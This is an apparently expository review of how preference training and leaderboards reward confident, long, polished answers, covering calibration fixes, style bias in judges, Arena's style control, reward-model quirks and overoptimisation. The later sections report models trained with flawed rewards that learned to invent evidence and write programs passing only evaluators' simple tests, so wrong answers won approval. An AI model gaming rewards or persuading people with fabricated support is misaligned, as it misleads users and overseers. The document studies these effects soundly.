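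### Remedies

One approach is to match the wording to the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses where the explanation a reader saw happened to be doubtful for a low probability, moderately confident for a middling one, or confident for a high one. Readers' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could now recognise a doubtful answer but usually didn't know the right one. The method also depends on the internal probability being reliable, and GPT-4's became less reliable during reinforcement learning.

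Leng and colleagues tried to correct the reward. Their first method, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on answers with confidence scores attached. It learns to score a preferred answer higher when the stated confidence is high, and a rejected answer higher when the stated confidence is low. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the algorithm that adjusts the language model.) The other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what is left, and then adjusts the score:

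new reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward for an answer that scores one point above the recent average, and subtracts 0.8 if the answer scores one point below it. In the second case, the model would have received a higher reward by expressing doubt.

The table gives the calibration error of Llama3-8B, in points, when it answered directly without reasoning first.

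| Test | Accuracy after ordinary RLHF | Error before RLHF | Error after ordinary RLHF | Error with PPO-M | Error with PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 91% | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76% | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Professional knowledge | 50% | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Object counting | 49% | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47% | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
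| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Both methods reduced the error on every test, and the models scored about as well as before on general conversation. But the methods helped least where the model most needed to express doubt. On GSM8K, the model trained with PPO-C still claimed about 91% confidence on average and was right 10% of the time. Its AUC across the six tests ranged from 0.49 to 0.59, so its stated confidence was of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. The training had mostly lowered the model's confidence in all its answers, much as a higher threshold makes a fish snap less at everything.

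The formula for PPO-C suggests two reasons. First, it judges an answer by the reward model's score, so a wrong answer with a high score earns a bonus for certainty. Second, the reward is linear in stated confidence. If an answer's expected score is above average, the model earns the most by stating 100% confidence, and if it is below average, by stating 0%.

A squared penalty would fix the second problem. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the model's stated confidence. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.30 for claiming 100%, 0.25 for claiming 50%, and 0.21 for claiming 70%, which is the lowest possible, so it does best by reporting its confidence honestly. But calculating the penalty requires knowing which answers are right, and Leng and colleagues designed their methods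 to work without that information.

Kalai and colleagues would change the tests instead. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, with one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a mistake. A model with probability p of being right should then answer only if:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points (the paper misprints this as two), so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The test has to state the threshold because otherwise nothing determines how cautious a model should be, and the scoring could be called unfair to a cautious model or a bold one. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt the rule, since developers can ignore a separate test of honesty if it counts for little on the main leaderboards.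 They did not try the rule on any model. It also requires questions with known answers, and much of the advice and explanation people ask for has no known answer.

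## Fluent and well-formatted answers

A reader may trust an answer simply because it is easy to read, even if nothing in it claims certainty. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy a person finds it to take in information. Well-written prose is only one source of it. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) also lists strong contrast between figure and background, legible handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent.

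In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in red or blue, which stood out more than the green, yellow or light blue of the others. The students judged statements true more often when the colour stood out, although the colour was unrelated to whether they were true.

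The effect was small. The averages for clear and faint colours differed by 0.13 standard deviations (d = 0.13). Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues estimated it at d = 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies.

### When ease is a good guide

Relying on ease makes sense if people mostly hear true things. There is one right answer to which country a city is in and there are many wrong ones, so the right answer tends to come up more often, and each hearing makes it easier to process. Suppose a person has already heard 30% of the true statements on a subject and 10% of the false ones. (These numbers are invented.) If half the statements in a quiz are true, the chance that a statement the person has heard before is true is:

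0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 75%

The colour of the lettering has no such connection with truth, but it produces a similar feeling. Trusting that feeling therefore resembles the way the water mite grabs at vibrations.

Clear writing was probably evidence that the writer knew the subject, since someone who could write a clear, well-organised explanation of tax law had usually studied some tax law. A language model can write clearly whether or not it has the facts right, so clear writing is now weaker evidence.

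People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood. The usual association of ease with truth was harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast. But this kind of learning requires finding out that easy statements were false, which people who rate chatbot answers seldom do.

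All these experiments used short, isolated statements. They make a bias towards polished answers plausible, but someone still had to test for it with answers of realistic length.

### Polished mistakes

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions that varied in length, language mistakes and factual errors, then edited any answer that didn't fit the design. The major factual errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

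The evaluators were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree (the "experts"), GPT-4 itself and Anthropic's Claude-1. They compared answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The ratings centre on 1000, and the gap between two of them predicts how a comparison will go, with a tie counting as half a win:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

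| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The crowdworkers only slightly preferred the correct answer to the one with major errors. Their ratings of the two answers differed by 66 points, which gives the correct answer an expected score of 59%, compared with 83% for the experts' 270-point difference. The crowdworkers also rated the answer with major errors above a correct answer half as long.

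Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate factual errors more favourably than brevity or bad grammar, but their table only partly supports this. The experts rated the short answer and the ungrammatical one well above the one with major errors. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also preferred the short correct answer to the one with major errors, though they rated the ungrammatical answer lowest. The crowdworkers preferred major errors to bad grammar by only 10 points, or an expected score of 51%.

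The crowdworkers may have been inattentive rather than biased, since random votes would give every answer a rating near 1000. Their agreement with the experts was only 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they weren't voting entirely at random, because they rated the longer version higher in all six pairs that differed only in length. A model trained on their votes would learn to write longer answers but learn little about accuracy.

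Wu and Aji also asked evaluators to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 noticeably better at penalising factual errors but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' ratings.

### What model judges reward

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined model judges more closely using Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. Four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria. Across the models under test, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the score for style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

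The correlation for style is so high that it raises doubts about what the judges were rating. A judge that has already chosen an answer may give it a high mark for style, which would put the correlation near 1 even if style had played no part in the choice.

Feuer and colleagues avoided this problem by altering one model's answers and measuring how far its score fell. They changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example changing a condition from always true to never true. They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers in other ways, with instructions not to change the facts.

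| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As compressed as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating | 96% |

Sarcasm affects every sentence of a long answer, whereas one false statement leaves most of it intact. But the judge barely marked down the false statement, which could harm a user who acts on the answer far more than sarcasm would. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, and stronger judges may catch more errors.

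Newer work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) introduces a test in which model judges assess complete scientific ideas, each presented in several ways with the same content. Style biased the judges' assessments. The paper proposes keeping the judge unchanged and adding a module that identifies stylistic features and guides the judge in discounting them.

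### Correcting a leaderboard for style

Users of Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) vote between two anonymous answers. Feuer and colleagues found that, across eight leading models, Arena scores had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with scores on two collections of questions with known answers. The correlations for Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a model as the judge, were 0.51 and 0.40. Eight models are too few for precise figures, but human voters seem to have tracked correctness somewhat better than the model judge did.

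Such votes also select among models, because a high rank brings publicity. If voters like tidy formatting for its own sake, models that format their answers tidily will rise in the rankings.

In August 2024 the research group that ran the site introduced a correction called style control, which it described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It extends the regression that AlpacaEval uses for length to three kinds of formatting, and so separates the gap in skill between two models from a gap in style:

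style gap = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold text

Each term is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, rescaled so that the four terms can be compared. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The leaderboard then ranks models by skill alone.

If one unit on this scale is one standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time. An answer of equal length that is one unit ahead on lists, headings and bold text together wins 52% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long. Much of the apparent preference for formatting is therefore a preference for length.

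Rankings still moved a good deal, partly because many models had almost equal scores.

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

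Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, tied with much larger models before the corrections for length and formatting, but fell behind them afterward. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction.

The site's operators later added emoji and emotional tone to the correction, using a Gemini model to classify each answer's tone. According to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. After this change, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell.

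### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download in April 2025. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog, Meta reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version it had released.

After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison quotes, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to update its policies and add the downloadable version to the site. AINews reports that this version ranked below several older models, including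 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in Meta's defence that LMArena did not explicitly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. But Meta did not warn readers that the result did not measure the model they could download.

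None of these statements explains how Meta customised the model. Meta may have trained it on preferences, picked it from many candidates or done both.

### Picking the best of many versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many versions anonymously on the site, and that only the version a developer released needed a public score. They counted 27 versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had entered its own models.

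Choosing the highest of many scores can raise a model's rank through luck alone, because a limited number of votes measures popularity imprecisely. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points each way, and four other models ranked between them. With those margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high.

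Versions can also differ in how much voters like them. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a larger model that had done about equally well on internal tests. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

The paper's simulations are less useful because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

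In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. It adds that its rules on testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site could handle.

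LMArena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of a taste that voters share. If one of 27 versions wins because it uses more headings and emoji, later voters with the same taste will also prefer it, and its score will stay high. LMArena would count that version as better, but whether it is depends on why voters like headings and emoji. Willison made a related complaint that an earlier reply from LMArena ignored the incentive to enter dozens of versions and keep only the winner.

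Developers can also train on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena answers that a language model judges that test, so the result is not evidence about human voters. The model may also have improved because it had trained on similar questions rather than because it had learned which style the judge favours.

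LMArena has since changed its rules. Its September 2025 policy allows all developers to test several versions of a model and marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release, which helps correct for scores that were high by luck (LMArena, 2025). Singh and colleagues had also asked LMArena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a developer could test at once, for example to three, but the policy does neither.

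Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records other biases that the site has found since. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new format, in which some ordinary chats turn into comparisons partway through. In these votes, users tended to favor the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term to its regression for each bias, which changed how it counted the votes but didn't remove the voters' biases.

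### When layout is part of the quality

Good layout can make an answer more useful. Numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking or repairing something, and headings help a reader skip to the relevant part. If voters prefer formatted answers for these reasons, style control removes credit for real usefulness from the score.

This objection overstates the regression's crudeness, because each model has its own skill term. A model that gives consistently better answers and also uses more headings can still get credit for the better answers. But like the correction for length, the regression can credit style with an advantage that came from content, because a model probably writes more and adds more structure when it has more to explain. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps may make an answer both longer and better.

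The value of layout also seems to depend on the task. In August 2025 LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently when models answered using web search. It went back to scores not corrected for style as the default on its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

In other respects the correction doesn't go far enough. It counts useful and decorative headings alike. It also doesn't measure how smoothly the prose reads, although grammar strongly affected the model judges' decisions in Wu and Aji's experiment. A model that writes smooth but empty answers of ordinary length, with few lists, would keep its whole advantage.

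LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Arena's later work on tone was also observational. A randomised trial that counted only votes would still show only what voters prefer. To find out whether layout helps voters, researchers would have to show people the same answer in two layouts and test what they understood or whether they noticed a mistake, much as Steyvers and colleagues did with longer and shorter explanations.

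## Reward models with preferences no one intended

People favour long, confident and well-formatted answers to some degree, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score such answers highly. It can also give high scores to features that no rater meant to reward. Biologists found the same problem on a small scale in the 1990s, when they trained artificial neural networks to choose mates.

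### The bird with the longer tail

Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, argued that every mechanism for recognising signals has "inevitable biases in response", and that these may be enough to explain exaggerated male ornaments. Their evidence came from a tiny neural network, which Kamo described in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology* (2000). It had an artificial retina of 36 cells, a middle layer of ten cells and one output cell that accepted or rejected an image. It learned to accept a crude picture of a bird with a tail two squares long, which represented a male of its own species, and to reject the same bird with a tail one square long, which represented a male of another species.

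When Enquist and Arak showed the network new pictures, it accepted some that resembled the correct male, much as animals do. It also responded more strongly to tails longer than the one it had learned to accept. Training can produce this effect, called peak shift, because learning to accept one tail also raises the response to similar tails, and learning to reject another lowers the response to tails like it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that learning to accept a tail of length two adds 10 points to the response at that length and 8 at length three, while learning to reject a shorter tail subtracts 5 and 1. The net response is then 5 for the correct tail and 7 for the longer one. According to Kamo, a second paper by Arak and Enquist that year found a similar bias in networks that had learned to tell apart flowers with different petal lengths.

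In 1995, Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford thought such networks were too simple to represent an animal's recognition system. They also doubted that the networks' response to exaggerated signals closely paralleled peak shift in animals. John Endler and Alexandra Basolo replied in 1998 that more complex networks should have more hidden preferences.

Attempts to repeat the work gave the critics some support. Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa rebuilt the bird network and trained populations of 20 copies for 10,000 generations. In each generation, the ten networks that made the best decisions left two copies each, with small random changes. The final networks accepted the correct tail 98.1% of the time and the short tail 2.6% of the time. They often accepted a longer tail, but less often than the correct one. Kamo suspected that Enquist and Arak had trained their networks imperfectly, perhaps by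 stopping too early, but their paper gave too little detail to tell.

Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, reran a related 1994 experiment in which Enquist and Arak trained networks to recognise coloured patterns in different positions and orientations, while the patterns evolved to be easier to recognise. The patterns became symmetrical, which seemed to explain why animals so often have symmetrical markings. But the networks had seen the patterns rotated only by quarter turns. When Bullock and Cliff used sixteen orientations instead of four, the patterns evolved towards a single bright colour. The networks favoured patterns that looked the same after a rotation, and symmetry was enough for that when the only rotations were quarter turns.

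These results also complicate Endler and Basolo's claim that networks trained on the same target can end up with different hidden preferences. Kamo's repeated runs produced completely different connection weights but similar behaviour. In Bullock and Cliff's simulations, however, the winning colour depended partly on the network's random starting weights.

Hidden preferences can arise even without careless training. Kamo also trained networks to accept single notes with their natural harmonics and reject noise. The networks came to prefer consonant chords to dissonant ones without any training on chords. *Neural networks predict response biases of female túngara frogs* (1998) brought this work closer to real animals by evolving networks to respond to the túngara frog's call. Small networks can therefore acquire preferences that nobody trained into them, but an experimenter can't assume that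 those preferences favour exaggeration or would survive a change in the set-up.

### Scoring every word

Preference training teaches a language model to score well with the reward model, so the reward model's preferences matter even if they don't resemble a person's. The objection that a small network is not a brain therefore doesn't apply to reward models.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for unintended preferences in ten openly available reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens each, and those built on Gemma 2 about 256,000. Nine of the ten models were among the top 20 in RewardBench's public ranking.

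The reward models overvalued tokens that are common in text. Although they were trained for similar purposes, they also differed considerably from one another, even when they came from the same developer. Two reward models with similar benchmark scores may therefore not be interchangeable, since a language model trained against one could learn habits that the other would have discouraged.

Some of the rankings are hard to explain as anyone's considered opinion. In one two-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" scored highest, and the lowest-scoring words were mostly slurs and words for violence. "Pathologist" was also among the lowest, at −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. The reward models also gave low scores to words for some groups, including "Jews" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training reward models to prefer harmless answers. If raters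 often rejected hateful answers that mentioned a group, a reward model could have learned to mark down the mention as well as the hatred. Kamo's networks generalised from rejected images in a similar way.

Reward models don't usually judge one-word answers, and developers don't train language models on such answers alone. Scoring single words also can't reveal a preference that appears only across a sentence or a page. Christian and colleagues extended the search to longer sequences, but there are too many possible paragraphs to score them all.

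### Searching for biases in whole answers

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to propose and test possible biases in how reward models score full answers. They studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.

1. The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests for a how-to guide, and had language models write realistic questions on each.
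2. Six open models answered the questions, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then listed features that seemed more common in the high-scoring ones.
3. To test a feature, a language model rewrote answers to include it and changed as little else as possible. The researchers measured how much the reward changed, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which version was better.
4. They kept the features that most raised the reward while making the answer worse in Claude's judgement. A language model proposed variations on these, and the cycle began again.

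A feature counted as a bias if it raised the average reward and Claude, the judge, preferred the version with the feature less than half the time. The researchers checked these features with three different rewriting models and removed any that people would not mind. That left 17 candidates from seven of the topics. Ten of them gave significant results on new questions for both the reward model and the judge.

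The candidates included ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that vigilance shows responsible scepticism. The strangest was putting three spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search pursued after one sampled answer happened to contain a typing error.

| Round | Feature | Average change in reward | How often Claude preferred the version with it |
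|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model correctly penalized misspellings and repeated words, but it rewarded extra spaces. These figures are rough because they come from the small batches that guided the search. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the preference usually appeared where the question called for plain conversational text.

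The search also found that, on questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher rewards to answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader bias and tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but Claude preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% chance that an evaluator would choose the answer with the false details.

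Preferences also varied with the topic. Across a broad mix of questions, the reward model favoured only one of seven kinds of formatting, bold text. For how-to questions, it also strongly favoured lists. An audit that averages over all topics could miss a preference like this, and correcting for it on every topic could penalise answers that had nothing wrong with them.

The search will have missed some biases because it starts from features that already appear in sampled answers. In a test with biases the researchers had planted, it did best when a feature appeared in some answers but not others. The study also covers only one reward model and relies on Claude to decide what counts as worse. Claude may share some of the reward model's biases, and the search would miss those. The 17 candidates included triple spaces, which few readers would defend, but also advising a distressed person to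 see a mental health professional, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that advice makes an answer worse.

### Copied from raters or not

Disagreement between a reward model and a judge does not show where the reward model's preference came from. The preference for invented details could come from the raters' own choices, since raters who don't check facts may well pick the more specific answer. The preference for triple spaces seems less likely to have come from raters.

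The direct way to test whether a reward model learned a preference from people is to show them pairs of answers that differ only in the feature it favors. If they favor the feature too, the model may have learned the preference from them. If they are indifferent or prefer answers without it, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found for padded answers, the preference originated in the model. Ideally, the test would use the same people whose choices trained the model, because another group may have different tastes.

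A second test is to build reward models from different language models using the same preference data. If a bias comes from the language model rather than the raters, it should change when the language model does. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports this experiment. Existing reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed systematically in the values they favoured. The differences appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models from different language models, controlling the source and amount of preference data.

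The researchers also found a trace of the bias before any preference training. They treated the difference between two language models' log probabilities as a reward score, and these scores showed the same pattern of bias as the finished reward models. This is strong evidence that at least some preferences come from the first stage of training. Overvaluing common words could have the same source, because a model that predicts text has to give common words a high probability, but that would need a separate test.

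A preference that comes from the starting model can still have a human origin, because people wrote the text the model first learned from, although they weren't rating answers at the time. Such a bias resembles the water mite's habit of grabbing at vibrations, which also developed for another task. The preference for triple spaces seems more like a by-product of how the receiver works, but this is a guess until someone finds out whether it comes from the starting model, the preference data or an accident of training.

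*One Bias After Another* (2026) compares five reward models, three of which share the Skywork training process but start from different language models. One of those three is the model that Wang and colleagues searched. Comparing existing reward models takes less compute than training new ones, but it can't separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of its size unless the sizes match. Two of the three Skywork models have the same size, eight billion parameters.

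### When the score keeps rising

A small mistake in a reward model may do no harm if developers optimise only lightly for its scores. If they push harder, the language model's answers can get worse while their scores continue to rise, which researchers call overoptimisation. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this by using a large reward model in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. When the researchers selected answers or trained a language model for high scores from a small reward model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

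For best-of-n sampling, in which the user sees the highest-scoring of n answers, they found that true quality followed a simple curve:

true quality = d × (a − b × d)

True quality here means improvement over the original model, as measured by the large reward model. The distance d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, which measures how much the selection has changed the probabilities of different answers. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how fast the reward model's mistakes offset that improvement. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10. In general, quality peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to zero at d = a / b.

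The number of answers needed to reach a distance d grows very quickly with d. The divergence for best-of-n sampling is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 16 answers gives a d of about 1.35. Reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers to each question, so a developer whose reward model had these values could ignore the peak. If b were 0.3 instead, quality would peak at about 43 answers, which a developer could easily generate.

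Whether quality falls depends on the kind of mistakes the reward model makes. If its scores were slightly too high or too low at random, the highest-scoring answer would still tend to be good, and quality would rise more slowly than the score without falling. But if the reward model gives very high scores to a few kinds of bad answer, such as answers full of invented details, a wide enough search will find them.

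A reward model supplied the "true quality" scores in this experiment, so the curve shows only how two reward models' scores diverge, and people might have disagreed with both. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported a similar decline with direct preference optimization and related methods, which suggests that the problem does not depend on having a separate reward model.

Wang and colleagues caution that a language model may never learn to exploit some of the biases they found, because it so rarely produces the features those biases favor. None of their sampled answers had triple spaces between words. If preference training worked ideally, a reward advantage of 0.41 with β set to 0.1 would multiply the odds of a feature by about 60. If one answer in a million had triple spaces before training, about 60 in a million would have them after it. But 14.8% of the sampled answers about made-up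 events already claimed to report the results of a search. If that claim earned the same advantage, it would appear in about 91% of such answers after training.

A rare feature can still matter if someone adds it on purpose, and researchers have shown that text can be tuned to raise a model judge's score.

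## Wrong or harmful answers that win approval

Gao and his colleagues used a reward model in place of the truth when they measured overoptimisation, and no people judged the answers. To test whether preference training makes a model's wrong answers more likely to convince people, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the evaluators don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

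### Before and after training

The experiment used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset by choosing one of two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle from the APPS collection. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests. Each puzzle had 34 tests on average.

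Wen and colleagues started with two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, and trained each on examples of its task. They then applied RLHF. For the reading task they did this twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for the programming task, so they based the reward on how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest of the problem's own tests.

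People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Correct judgements earned more money.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
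|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were barely more accurate. The last column gives the evaluators' false positive rate, which covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

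On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the later version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the rise in mistakes. The rise was also widespread, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

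The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. The earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but the trained version's looked like support, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. The trained model also picked out genuine fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong option. It stuck to its conclusion, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

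The programs written after training were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on tests, and these programs were good at passing simple tests, including ones the evaluators made up on the spot. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the one written after training passed only 26.8%. But the earlier program failed the first test the evaluator tried, while the later one passed every test the evaluator tried.

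Wen and colleagues also ran the experiment with rewards only for correct outputs. The models' answers became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. In the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing, since the training did not reward good explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. It therefore seems that the flawed reward made the errors persuasive, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

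### A reward model without the story

That flawed reward may have been unusual. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reading task worked very differently from what the original paper suggests. During training, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they could score an argument on how plausible it sounded but not on whether it was true.

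The language model was also missing most of the story, because the code cut off each passage after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model without that information can learn to argue well but not to answer correctly. When they repeated the training, their models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

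They then retrained with the general reward model and gave both models the whole story, using Llama 3.1 because it can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near chance, 50%, in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the newer model or the new prompts had been enough to remove it.

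Wen and colleagues said the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check an answer against its source either. This has some merit, since a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read and the human evaluators had three minutes. But the paper didn't mention that the stories were missing, and it presented the set-up as standard practice, although a developer who wanted accurate answers about a text would normally let the model read it.

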